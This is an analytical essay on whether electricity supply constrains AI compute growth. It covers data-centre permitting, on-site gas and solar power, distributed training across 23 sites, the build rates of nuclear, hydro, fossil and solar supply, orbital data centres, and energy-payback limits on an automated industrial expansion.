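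The developer applied for permits for two separate plants and offered to cap the emissions of one at 248.9 tons. New Mexico's regulator said it couldn't enforce a limit so close to the threshold. After 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew the plan in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide. In August, the state's supreme court paused the new permit proceedings.

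The campus also has no gas. Its pipeline was due in mid-August but didn't yet have an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first deliveries in April or May 2027. Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice to protect itself financially if the project is delayed or cancelled, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

Local opposition is spreading too. A Bloom Energy report counted at least 18 state bills and 86 local moratoriums proposed by May 2026, according to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. Bloom sells fuel cells to data centres, so it benefits when the grid looks unreliable, but bills and moratoriums are easy to count.

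It is harder to tell how much all this reduces construction. NYU DRI says that nearly half of the 12 GW planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis rejects such claims and expects 21 GW to be added that year. Counts of "planned" capacity can include projects with no customer, money or equipment, so a high failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that serious projects are failing.

### The case that power is the limit

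*The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), concludes that "power supply, not silicon" now limits how quickly anyone can deploy new computing. Its proposed law holds that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, from chips to software.

The law is much the same as the formula for effective compute, with chips and software combined into one factor. It would hold whichever factor was scarce, so it can't show that power is the scarce one. To support that claim, CSIS relies partly on ASML, the main supplier of the machines that print advanced chips. In 2024, ASML warned investors that energy use could in the future "set a ceiling on training capability" if the industry didn't deal with its cost and power problems.

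Heads of AI companies have been more direct. Works in Progress quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang saying that every future data centre will be "power-limited". OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that the abundance of energy would limit the abundance of AI. Both men had something to gain from saying this, since Nvidia advertises its chips' performance per watt and Congress can make power stations easier to build. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. His remark is better evidence because it concerns a decision.

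Epoch AI's December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky, also at Epoch AI, gives two of the main reasons. First, American electricity supply and demand both hardly grew for many years, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed roughly flat, so the lack of supply growth doesn't show that the country can't build more capacity. Second, electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford whatever it costs to power them.

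### What developers could afford to pay

The second reason is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) estimates that a 10 GW project would cost about $150 billion for servers and $90 billion for buildings, or about $24 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt of capacity running at full power for five years uses 43.8 billion kilowatt-hours.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity over five years | Total cost | Increase in total |
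| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cents | $4.4 billion | $28.4 billion | – |
| 20 cents | $8.8 billion | $32.8 billion | 15% |
| 50 cents | $21.9 billion | $45.9 billion | 62% |
| $1 | $43.8 billion | $67.8 billion | 139% |

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up 15% of the total cost. The share rises to about a fifth if the buildings last fifteen years, so that only a third of their cost is counted in the first five. It would fall if the total also included staff, repairs and interest. Doubling the price of electricity raises the cost of AI computing by 15 to 20%, which is less than half the percentage gain in chips' operations per joule in one year.

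Waiting for power costs more than buying expensive power. Servers worth $15 billion that become obsolete in five years lose $250 million in value a month, even if they sit idle. The electricity to run them costs $73 million a month at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

AI companies may earn enough to pay much higher prices for electricity. Holbrook and colleagues say selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $11 per kilowatt-hour. This can't be typical, because 30 GW would then earn $3 trillion a year, far more than AI companies take in. But even a tenth of that revenue per kilowatt-hour would be more than ten times the ordinary price of electricity.

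In the short run, though, a higher bid for a turbine only moves one buyer ahead of another in the queue. Companies already buy each other's places. Holbrook and colleagues describe one that paid 16% above the original price for a turbine slot, or 46% with all costs included, to get delivery years sooner. Over a longer period, high prices bring in new suppliers. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year.

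### Generating power on site

Many developers have stopped waiting for the grid and are installing behind-the-meter power, which is electricity generated at the site that uses it. xAI did this early. When its Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

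In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. By September 2026, OpenAI was about to start up a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computers and no grid supply. Its more than five hundred gas engines, at 4.25 MW each, can generate at least 2.1 GW, about 50% more than the computers draw. The extra capacity powers cooling and keeps the site running while some engines are under repair.

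Engines have become popular because turbines are sold out. Holbrook and colleagues report that the first free turbine slots are now after 2030, partly because data centres are competing with utilities for them. Utilities are much less interested in engines. One manufacturer, INNIO, plans to increase its engine production from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030.

SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power for AI, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. If every site needed as much spare capacity as the Texas campus, 75 GW would run about 50 GW of computers. Only about 3 GW of computers will be running on on-site power by the end of 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028, but so much is still undelivered that their forecast depends on gas, permits and workers arriving on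 time.

A site without a grid connection also has to keep its own supply stable, which is hard during training because thousands of chips start and stop work together. At xAI's first Memphis site, the load jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wore out the turbine shafts until the company added 150 megawatts of batteries. Protecting against short circuits is also harder with batteries, solar panels and fuel cells, because circuit breakers trip on a surge of current and these sources produce a much smaller surge than engines do.

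Solar power with batteries needs no gas pipeline and avoids most of the permit problems. Crusoe and Redwood Materials have run a small data centre in Nevada on 12 megawatts of solar panels and used electric car batteries since June 2025, with the grid as a backup. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. A gigawatt version would need a lot of land and storage.

### Using the grid when it is idle

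Grids have to meet peak demand, so much of their capacity sits idle for most of the year. In 2024, 42% of the Texas grid's capacity went unused half the time. A data centre that agreed to use less power during peaks could use this capacity without waiting for new power stations.

American grids could supply many more data centres if the centres slightly reduced their electricity use. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that a 0.25% cut in their yearly consumption, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, would let the grids supply a further 76 GW of data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a figure of roughly 100 GW from a Duke University study.

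Operators already accept more downtime than this. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta aims for only 99% availability at many of its own AI data centres, which allows 88 hours of interruption a year. But they doubt that flexible demand will spread quickly, because contracts and grid rules assume a constant supply. Texas has started to change its rules. A data centre there can now connect at full size if the grid operator can reduce its power use when power lines are overloaded.

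Flexibility also gives a one-off gain. Once data centres have filled the idle hours, further growth needs new generation.

### One training run at 23 sites

Training the largest models adds a difficulty, because it has usually required a lot of power in one place. EPRI estimated that the biggest training runs drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and would exceed 4 GW by 2030. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW.

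Epoch AI worked out how to split a 10 GW training run between 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre-optic ring would connect them. Each site would have a full copy of the model and use its own share of each batch of training text to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The sites would then combine their results and apply the same update to every copy.

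The method works only if combining the results takes much less time than calculating them:

1. The run processes 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million updates.
2. To finish in 100 days, each update has to take about 4.8 seconds.
3. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fibre.
4. Sending the updates for a model with 72 trillion parameters brings the total to about 220 milliseconds, if each link carries 6 million gigabits a second.

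Even if the chips sat idle while they waited, training would take only about 5% longer. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings. NVIDIA has tried a similar method on a much smaller model at two sites 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI chose a demanding case, because reinforcement learning, which now takes a large share of training, is easier to divide between sites. Training runs may also stay smaller than EPRI expected. EPRI assumed that training computation would keep growing about fourfold a year, but Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, under a quarter of EPRI's figure for Grok 3 in early 2025.

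Spreading a training run across several sites avoids the need to find enough power in one place, but it doesn't reduce the total power needed. The 23 gas plants have spare capacity because they are kept for peaks in demand, so the design partly depends on the same idle hours as flexible demand. Epoch AI acknowledges that these particular plants probably couldn't supply that much power. It also expects companies to build single large sites for as long as they can, because those are simpler to run.

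### Chips, memory and power

A working data centre needs both chips and power, and both are in short supply. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a lack of power was not leaving chips unsold. Buyers are also paying 46% extra for turbines, which they would not do if chips were the only shortage. Different projects are waiting for different things. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published the same month, lists shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit), as well as delays in grid connections.

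AI's continued growth is weaker evidence against a power shortage than it seems. Epoch AI's 30 GW figure is based on chips sold, so it would include chips in a warehouse without electricity. The Week cites a Bloomberg warning that companies could end up with more chips than working data centres to hold them. It also cites a suggestion in The Wall Street Journal that chipmakers may be unable to tell how much data-centre capacity is being built and how much is idle. The record for the largest site, which has kept doubling, is better evidence because it measures power capacity at actual sites.

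Power may become the tighter limit within a few years. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that new factories should ease the shortages of chips and memory by late 2027 or early 2028, while growing demand for power could halt new construction by 2030. The tenfold gap in the headline is misleading, because it seems to come from comparing growth rates. Since 2000, data centres' demand has grown by 19% a year and the American grid by 2%. At those rates, data centres would go from 5% of grid capacity in 2025 to about 11% in 2030, which would seriously strain the grid but would not make demand ten times supply.

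### A sudden surge in demand

These forecasts all assume that the near future will resemble the recent past. EPRI assumes that training computation will keep growing and that chips will become 33 to 52% more efficient each year. Ostrovsky extends the yearly doubling, the IEA bases its projection on governments' stated policies, and SemiAnalysis adds up projects and expected chip sales. None models an intelligence explosion, in which AI developers might want ten times as much computing within a year.

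Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much power could be ready. Suppose a surge began at the end of 2026 and, in the best case for the United States, developers received all 75 GW of on-site generation now on order within two years, flexible demand freed 76 GW, and AI got all 30 GW of new firm grid capacity. That would add 181 GW. If AI capacity worldwide doubled during 2026 to about 60 GW, the extra power would bring it to about 240 GW, which is two doublings in two years and no faster than the recent pace. Other countries, especially China, could add more, but an explosion that needed power to double every month would use up the American additions in two months.

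Chips would probably run short at least as soon as electricity. Epoch AI studied a national AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and concluded that, for a while, power would be less of a bottleneck than chips. It also expected some gain from bringing existing computing under one organisation, which would take no new power.

AI companies could also try to buy power that others use. American industry draws 120 GW on average, and few factories could compete with a buyer willing to pay a dollar per kilowatt-hour. But regulators might not allow it. Texas regulators have let two data centres take power directly from existing plants only on condition that the plants can return full output to the grid within 30 minutes in an emergency.

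The quickest response would be to move chips from running models for users to research, which developers could do almost immediately and without new power. Bloom Energy's report says that running models for users now takes more than half of AI computing. If research uses all the rest, moving those chips would at least double the computing available for it. But developers could do this only once, and they would lose the revenue that pays for new chips and power stations.

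## Could biofuels, hydropower, fission or other sources grow fast enough?

Once AI developers have used the spare capacity on existing grids and bought what power they can from other users, AI's power use can grow only as fast as people build new supply. Each source has a limit on how much it could ever provide, set by farmland for biofuels and by rivers for hydropower, and a limit on how much people can build in a year. Arguments that energy will stop AI often treat these limits as the same, although only the second can change.

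If AI's power use doubles every year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it needs 30 GW of new supply in 2026, 60 GW in 2027, 120 GW in 2028 and 480 GW in 2030. These figures are averages over a whole year, while a power station's rated capacity is its maximum output. For each gigawatt of rated capacity, reactors deliver about 0.84 GW on average, dams 0.39 GW and solar panels 0.15 GW. The table below therefore compares sources by average output, counting 8.76 TWh a year as 1 GW.

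Most of the output figures are for 2025 and come from Fulghum and colleagues. Those for bioenergy and geothermal power are for 2024 and come from *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). Most of the figures for new capacity come from IRENA's *Renewable capacity highlights* (2026), but the fission figure comes from RenewEconomy. Several of the building times are rough, typical values.

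| Source | Average output (GW) | Rise in one year (GW) | Capacity added in 2025 (GW) | How much it could supply | Time to build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bioenergy (electricity) | 75 | 2 | 3.4 | 1 TW of fuel per 2 million km² of crops | 2 to 4 years |
| Hydropower | 507 | 0.3 | 18.4 | About 200 GW more from all projects in the pipeline | 5 to 15 years |
| Fission | 321 | 4 | 4.4 | Decades on known uranium, centuries with breeder reactors | 5 to 14 years |
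| Coal and gas | 1,986 | −3 | 83 (Chinese coal alone) | 1 TW for about 60 years from American coal | 3 to 6 years |
| Wind | 310 | 23 | 159 | 100 to 740 GW in the United States | 1 to 3 years |
| Geothermal | 11 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Little from natural steam, far more from deep rock | 5 to 10 years |
| Solar | 317 | 73 | 511 | 15 TW from 1% of the world's land | 1 to 2 years |
| Fusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | Vast, if it works | Unknown |

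Solar and wind together grew by 96 GW in a year, while everything else in the table grew by less than 4 GW. Biofuels, hydropower and fission hardly grew, so looking only at those three would give the false impression that energy supply as a whole hardly grows.

### How much land would 1 TW take?

According to *Basic Choices and Constraints on Long-Term Energy Supplies* (Weisz, 2004), modern farming yields 1 to 1.5 million kilograms of plant matter per square kilometre each year, and each kilogram holds about 17 megajoules. The lower yield gives 1.7 × 10^13 joules per square kilometre per year, or about 0.5 W per square metre averaged over the year. The higher yield gives about 0.8 W per square metre.

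Sunlight in the United States averages about 185 W per square metre, day and night, year-round. Weisz assumed that solar cells convert 10 to 20% of it, subtracted losses in transmission and storage, and found that 40,000 to 80,000 km² could deliver 670 GW, or 8 to 17 W per square metre. Newer panels convert more than 20%, but solar farms leave gaps between the rows, so 10 W per square metre is still a reasonable round figure.

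The areas needed for 1 TW are then:

- Energy crops: 10^12 W ÷ 0.5 W/m² = 2 × 10^12 m², or 2 million km².
- Solar farms: 10^12 W ÷ 10 W/m² = 10^11 m², or 100,000 km².

The crops would need more than all the arable land in the United States, which Weisz puts at 1.6 million km². The solar farms would need an area about the size of Iceland. Solar farms that matched the world's electricity output of 3.6 TW would need 360,000 km², roughly the area of Germany.

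The 0.5 W overstates how much electricity the crops could supply, because it is the heat they would give off when burned, and a power station turns only about a third of heat into electricity. Growing and processing the crops also takes fuel. Weisz estimated that the net yield, if there is one, is below 0.17 W per square metre before the power station's losses. Even at 0.17 W, 1 TW of electricity would take about 18 million km², more than all the world's cropland. Burning farm and forestry waste avoids the land problem, but the supply of waste is limited. The total supply of biofuels is therefore small, as well as slow to grow, and an intelligence explosion that depended on them would stop early.

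### Dams and hot rock

Hydropower is still the largest renewable source of electricity, but most of its growth has already happened. The world added 18.4 GW of ordinary hydropower in 2025, 96% of it in China, but droughts in Brazil, Türkiye and western Europe kept output almost flat. Since 2010, capacity has grown by 43% and output by only 29%, according to Fulghum and colleagues.

The International Hydropower Association's *The year of the ‘water battery’* (2026) counts 1,127 GW of projects at all stages of development. More than half of that is pumped storage, which pumps water uphill and releases it later, so it stores electricity without adding any. The other 506 GW would supply about 200 GW on average if the new dams performed like existing ones. If AI's power use doubled every year, it would use all of that by the end of 2028, before builders could finish most of the dams. Site C in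 Canada and the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, both fully commissioned in 2025, took about 10 and 14 years to build, respectively.

In 2025, China started work on the largest hydropower project ever attempted, on the Yarlung Zangbo river. It should generate about 34 GW on average, about three times as much as the Three Gorges Dam, currently the world's largest power station. That could run all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, with little to spare.

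Geothermal power is far smaller. Ordinary plants need steam or hot water near the surface, which few places have. Companies are trying to reach deeper hot dry rock, which holds far more heat, but the world added only 0.3 GW of geothermal capacity in 2025.

### A reactor takes five doublings

China is building nuclear reactors faster than any other country. pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) reports that 104 reactors started up worldwide over two decades and 101 closed. China opened 51 of them and closed none, so the number of reactors elsewhere fell by 48. According to IntelliNews, China had 64 GW of reactors operating in 2026 and about 42 GW more under construction.

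The IEA's *Renewables and nuclear keep growing and setting records* forecasts that China will bring almost 30 GW of new reactors into service from 2026 to 2030. These would deliver about 25 GW on average, so five years of the world's most determined nuclear programme would supply less than the growth in AI's power demand in 2026 alone. If every country built as much per head as China, the world would add some 35 GW of reactors a year, or 29 GW of average output. That would just about cover the growth in AI's demand in 2026, but only half of it in 2027.

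Building time is a problem even for a country with unlimited money. Of the reactors connected in 2025, the quickest to build, China's Zhangzhou 2, took 62 months, and the slowest, India's Rajasthan 7, took 163, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). If AI used 30 GW when construction began on a 62-month reactor and its demand doubled every year, it would need 36 times as much, or nearly 1,100 GW, when the reactor opened.

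Governments' targets add up to 1,457 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, more than three times today's. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, says tripling capacity would require about six times as many construction starts a year by the mid-2030s. Work began on 12 GW of reactors in 2025, so the world would have to start building 72 GW a year, which would supply about 60 GW on average. If AI's power use doubled every year, it would need that much new supply in 2027. Small reactors mass-produced in factories might eventually speed up construction, but the IEA doesn't expect the first American ones until after 2030.

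Uranium is much less of an obstacle. In 2004, Weisz calculated that American uranium would last 35 to 58 years if reactors replaced all the country's coal power. Breeder reactors, which turn more of the uranium into usable fuel, could extend the supply to many hundreds of years. An intelligence explosion might take only a few years, so fuel running out in 2060 would hardly affect it.

Fusion plants would have even more fuel, but none yet sells electricity. A very capable AI might solve the remaining scientific problems quickly, but somebody would still have to build the plants. The record of fission suggests that understanding a reactor doesn't make it quick to build. Engineers have understood fission reactors for seventy years, yet the quickest one finished in 2025 took five years to build.

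### The fossil-fuel stations that already exist

Existing coal and gas power stations are probably the largest source of extra electricity at short notice. IRENA counts 4.6 TW of fossil-fuel capacity. These stations supplied 57% of the world's electricity in 2025, or about 2.1 TW on average, so they ran at 45% of capacity. At 80%, they would supply another 1.6 TW, enough for more than five doublings of AI's present use.

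Not all of this extra output could be obtained, because grids keep some of the stations for peak demand, many stations are old, and mines, wells and pipelines would have to deliver almost 80% more fuel. Carbon emissions would also rise steeply. But even a tenth of the extra output would be 160 GW, more than all the reactors and dams likely to open in the next few years would add.

New fossil-fuel stations are slower because of the queues for turbines, but China added 83 GW of coal capacity in 2025. The IEA expects gas-fired output to grow by 2.6% a year until 2030, or about 20 GW a year at first, and coal-fired output to decline slightly.

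There is plenty of fuel in the ground. Weisz estimated that American coal reserves hold 5,667 quads of energy (a quad is about 10^18 joules). Burning that coal in power stations that turn a third of the heat into electricity would supply 1 TW for about 60 years.

### The case that supply will shrink

Some writers expect the world's total energy supply to fall. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *The great energy descent (short version)*, CB (2022) puts the chance of this happening within decades above 85%. Oil companies extracted the cheapest oil first, so CB expects production to decline before 2040, and gas and coal to last only a little longer.

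CB argues that alternatives would not fill the gap in time, because they depend on fossil fuels. Miners use diesel to dig up the metals for solar panels, factories burn coal to make steel and concrete, and ships and trucks burn oil to move the parts. Ores are also getting poorer, so each tonne of metal takes more energy to extract, and a new mine takes 7 to 15 years to open. High energy prices won't bring in enough investment, because economies tend to fall into recession once energy costs reach about 10% of GDP. In some of the resulting scenarios, nobody could develop advanced AI, which CB regards as a possible benefit because AI might cause human extinction.

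A commenter called Robin replied that manufacturers can already make solar cells and batteries without rare metals. Iron batteries are one example, and some solar films are so thin that a few million tonnes of material could cover the planet. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked why automation couldn't reduce the energy needed to build renewables, and suggested that batteries need to cover only a day or so if people build extra panels and keep some fossil fuel as a backup. CB answered that replacing factories and vehicles takes a long time and that backup plants and extra panels also require energy. Weisz reported that, as early as 1999, solar panels repaid the energy used to make them within three to seven years.

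So far, energy supply has grown more than pessimists expected. Over the past decade, the world's use of coal grew by 6%, oil by 9% and gas by 21%, while wind and solar power grew fivefold, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. The United States generated 1,807 TWh from gas in 2025, more than any other country, although Weisz had warned in 2004 that its proven reserves of natural gas would last "very few years". Proven reserves are a poor guide to what is in the ground, because companies keep finding more and learning to extract more. Oil production could still peak before 2040.

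The pessimists' argument about sudden shocks is stronger. Fulghum and colleagues count two major shocks in four years, one from Russia's invasion of Ukraine and one from the US and Israeli war with Iran. Supply chains for AI chips cross many borders, and a severe recession could end the investment that pays for the chips.

However, a gradual decline in supply would do little to stop AI while its share is still small, because AI could gain far more electricity by taking it from other uses than it would lose to the decline. Suppose the world's electricity supply fell by 2% a year for ten years, a total loss of 18%. If AI raised its share from 0.8% to 20%, its power would still grow about 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, compared with 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings, if supply stayed constant.

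### What solar power has done

The world's solar panels generated 256 TWh in 2015 and 2,778 TWh in 2025, nearly eleven times as much, and their output has recently doubled about every three years. In 2025, average solar output grew by 73 GW, more than twice what all the AI chips sold by the end of that year would draw at full power. Nuclear output grew by one-eighteenth as much that year.

More than half of the increase came from China. Its solar output rose by 336 TWh in a year, or 38 GW on average, which is more than the United Kingdom's total electricity demand and enough to run the world's AI chips. IRENA puts China's new solar capacity at 315 GW, against 34 GW in the United States. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives almost 370 GW for China, mainly because it counts what the panels produce before conversion to the alternating current that grids use.

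An energy source can grow fast without a national plan. In Pakistan, households and businesses bought so many solar panels that solar's share of electricity rose from 6.6% in 2022 to 18.8% in 2025. Fulghum and colleagues note that panel prices fell by 90% between 2015 and 2024.

Whether solar could keep up with AI depends on how long each keeps growing at its recent pace. The table compares the new supply AI would need each year with what solar would add in two cases. In the first, solar continues to double every three years. In the second, it grows by 600 TWh a year, the minimum average the IEA forecasts.

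| Year | AI, doubling yearly (GW) | Solar, doubling every three years (GW) | Solar, IEA forecast (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 30 | 82 | 68 |
| 2027 | 60 | 104 | 68 |
| 2028 | 120 | 131 | 68 |
| 2029 | 240 | 165 | 68 |
| 2030 | 480 | 208 | 68 |

AI's growth overtakes solar's in 2029 on the faster path and in 2028 on the IEA's. The large disagreement about solar power shifts the date by only a year because AI's demand grows so much faster than solar does in either forecast. The real dates would probably be earlier, since AI can't have all the new panels. Solar met three quarters of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, and other users would still want some of the new solar power.

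Growth in solar installations is also slowing. The capacity added each year grew by 85%, then by 32% and then by 12% in 2025, according to PV Tech. pv Europe reports an industry forecast that installations will fall by 8% in 2026, to 612 GW, with a 24% drop in China. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports a forecast of about 3.6 TW for 2025 to 2030. That averages 600 GW a year, so annual installations would barely grow.

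The causes look commercial and political. China replaced guaranteed prices for solar power with auctions in June 2025, and developers rushed to finish projects before the change. Many leading Chinese manufacturers have been selling panels at a loss. The industry could probably make more panels if AI companies offered to pay for them, so the forecasts reflect expected demand more than factory capacity.

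Batteries may be harder to get in sufficient numbers than solar panels. Running 1 GW of computers through 16 hours without much sun takes 16 gigawatt-hours of storage. Battery packs cost $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025 (Lempriere 2026, *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*), so this storage would cost $1.1 billion before installation, under 5% of the roughly $24 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the servers and buildings. Storage for three dark days would cost about $5 billion. But the world installed only about 250 gigawatt-hours of storage in 2025, enough for 16 GW of round-the-clock computing. Installations are growing by 46% a year, faster than solar itself but still slower than AI.

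Wind helps at night and in winter. Global wind output has roughly doubled in seven years, and the IEA expects it to grow around 10% a year, which would add about 31 GW of average output in 2026. Weisz's range for American wind power, 100 to 740 GW, is 2 to 14 times what the country's turbines now deliver. The United States installed 5.6 GW of turbine capacity in 2025, while China installed 119 GW, so the American building rate has little to do with the amount of wind available.

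### Data centres in orbit

Above the atmosphere, a panel that always faces the Sun receives about 1,360 W per square metre, seven times the American average on the ground. In a suitable orbit the sunlight is almost continuous, so the panel needs few batteries. It also needs no land or grid connection.

On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission gave SpaceX permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as AI data centres, a project called Starmind. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* reports that each satellite would use an average of 175 kilowatts for computing and up to 250 kilowatts at peak, so a million would use an average of 175 GW. Elon Musk expects launches to begin in the third quarter of 2027. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites and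 that Google put an experimental one into orbit in October.

The first difficulty is getting rid of heat, which a satellite can only radiate because it has no air or water to carry it away. A perfect radiator at temperature T (in kelvin) gives off 5.67 × 10^-8 × T^4 watts per square metre. Monitorul de Galati's *SpaceX vrea să lanseze până la un milion de sateliţi* describes two-sided radiators of about 110 m² on each satellite. If that is the area of one side, the two sides total 220 m². To shed 175 kilowatts, each square metre has to radiate about 800 W, which requires a temperature of 71 °C. Chips can run somewhat hotter, so the design seems workable at average load. At 250 kilowatts, the radiators would have to reach 103 °C, which is too hot for most chips to tolerate for long. Real radiators are less than perfect and also absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth, so the satellites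 would have little margin.

Weight is a harder test. PJ Media's *Waste Not, Want Not* (2026) quotes a SpaceX enthusiast's estimate that putting 1 GW in orbit would take 70 to 135 launches of Starship, the company's largest rocket, and cost $1.3 billion at a future price of $100 per kilogram. Those figures imply 13,000 tonnes per gigawatt, or 2.3 tonnes per satellite. That looks optimistic, because each satellite has to carry a rack of 72 graphics chips, radiators, coolant, and some 700 to 900 m² of solar panels. Satellites twice as heavy would need twice as many launches.

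At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity for a data centre on the ground would cost $4.4 billion. Launching would cost less than a third of that if SpaceX reached $100 per kilogram, but $13 billion at $1,000 per kilogram.

The full constellation would take roughly 12,000 to 24,000 Starship launches on the same estimate. SpaceX's record is 165 orbital flights in a year, all by its smaller Falcon 9 rocket (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). If the satellites lasted five years, replacing them would take 2,500 to 4,700 Starship launches every year.

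The licence requires SpaceX to have a tenth of the satellites in orbit by November 2035 and all of them by November 2040. A tenth is 17.5 GW, less than the growth in AI's power use on the ground in 2026. Musk hopes to go much faster, with 30 Starship launches a day by 2030. That would add 80 to 160 GW in orbit each year, which is more than solar power on Earth added in 2025. But if AI's power use were still doubling every year in 2030, this would be a sixth to a third of the new supply it would need that year.

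## How fast could automated industry build new power supply?

The forecasts for solar panels, dams and reactors all assume that people will do the building. If AI could do that work through robots, past growth would be a poor guide, because a shortage of workers would no longer hold construction back. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical production to speed up in three stages:

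1. AI directs human workers and makes them more productive, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots take over the physical work. Even with today's technology, robots and factories could then build a copy of themselves about once a year.
3. Very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows.

In the second stage, industry would double every year, as AI's power use does now. By comparison, world electricity demand would take 26 years to double at its recent pace.

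Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, attributes most of this difference to labour. An extra factory today is useless without people to staff it, so Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and machines. Robots would change this because factories can make them. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

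Energy supply has grown slowly partly because of labour, but also because American demand for electricity was flat for years. Past growth therefore doesn't show how fast people could build new supply, let alone how fast robots could.

### Energy payback time

Robots would still need energy to smelt metal, make plastic and move materials. The energy payback time of a power system is the time it takes to produce as much energy as people or robots used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

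This limits how fast the system can grow on its own energy. Call the system's power P and its payback time T, so that building a system of power P takes energy P × T. If all its output goes into building more capacity, then

dP/dt = P/T

The solution is P = P₀ × e^(t/T), so the system grows at a rate of 1/T. It can't grow faster than that even if robots, land and materials are free. The doubling time is T × ln 2, or 0.69 × T, so the ten-day panels could double every 6.9 days. This is less than ten days because the first new panels start powering the production of more before the ten days are up.

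A growth rate of g per year means a doubling time of (ln 2)/g years, so a rate of 0.69 doubles the system in one year.

Data centres tighten the limit, because energy used to run chips can't also be used to make solar panels. If a share s of the energy output goes into building new capacity, supply can grow at a rate of at most s/T, where T is the time a plant takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it. T is about a year for today's large solar farms, so a world that ran entirely on them would have to use 69% of its electricity to build more in order to double its supply every year.

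But a small part of a large energy system can grow much faster than this, because it can draw on the rest. For example, Chinese factories can make solar panels with electricity from coal. AI's 30 GW at the end of 2025 was less than 0.2% of the world's energy use, so the payback time of its power stations would hardly matter for several doublings. It becomes a constraint once AI and the industries that serve it use a large part of the world's energy.

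### What every industry needs from every other

Energy payback covers only one input. Binder used input-output tables to estimate how fast a whole automated economy could grow. In these tables, the American government records what each industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel demand in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

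The calculation starts from a simple balance. Let x be a list of how much each of about 400 industries produces in a year. Three tables, A, D and K, give the materials each industry uses up, the equipment it wears out and the equipment it has to own, all per unit of output. If nobody consumes anything and all output goes back into production, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The first two terms cover what the economy needs to keep running at its present size, and the third covers what it needs to grow at a rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it. In the tables, robots and computers are equipment that replaces workers.

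Binder finds that an economy using the methods of 2017 could double roughly every year. Longer calculations behind Binder's essay consider an economy with the same methods that also runs its factories around the clock and no longer needs offices or anything else that exists only for human workers. That economy would grow at a rate of 1.15 a year, doubling in just over seven months. If it ran on today's solar panels instead of fossil fuels, it would grow at a rate of 0.48 a year and double in 17 months.

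The same tables give each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need from it.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy | Payback with solar electricity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
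| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

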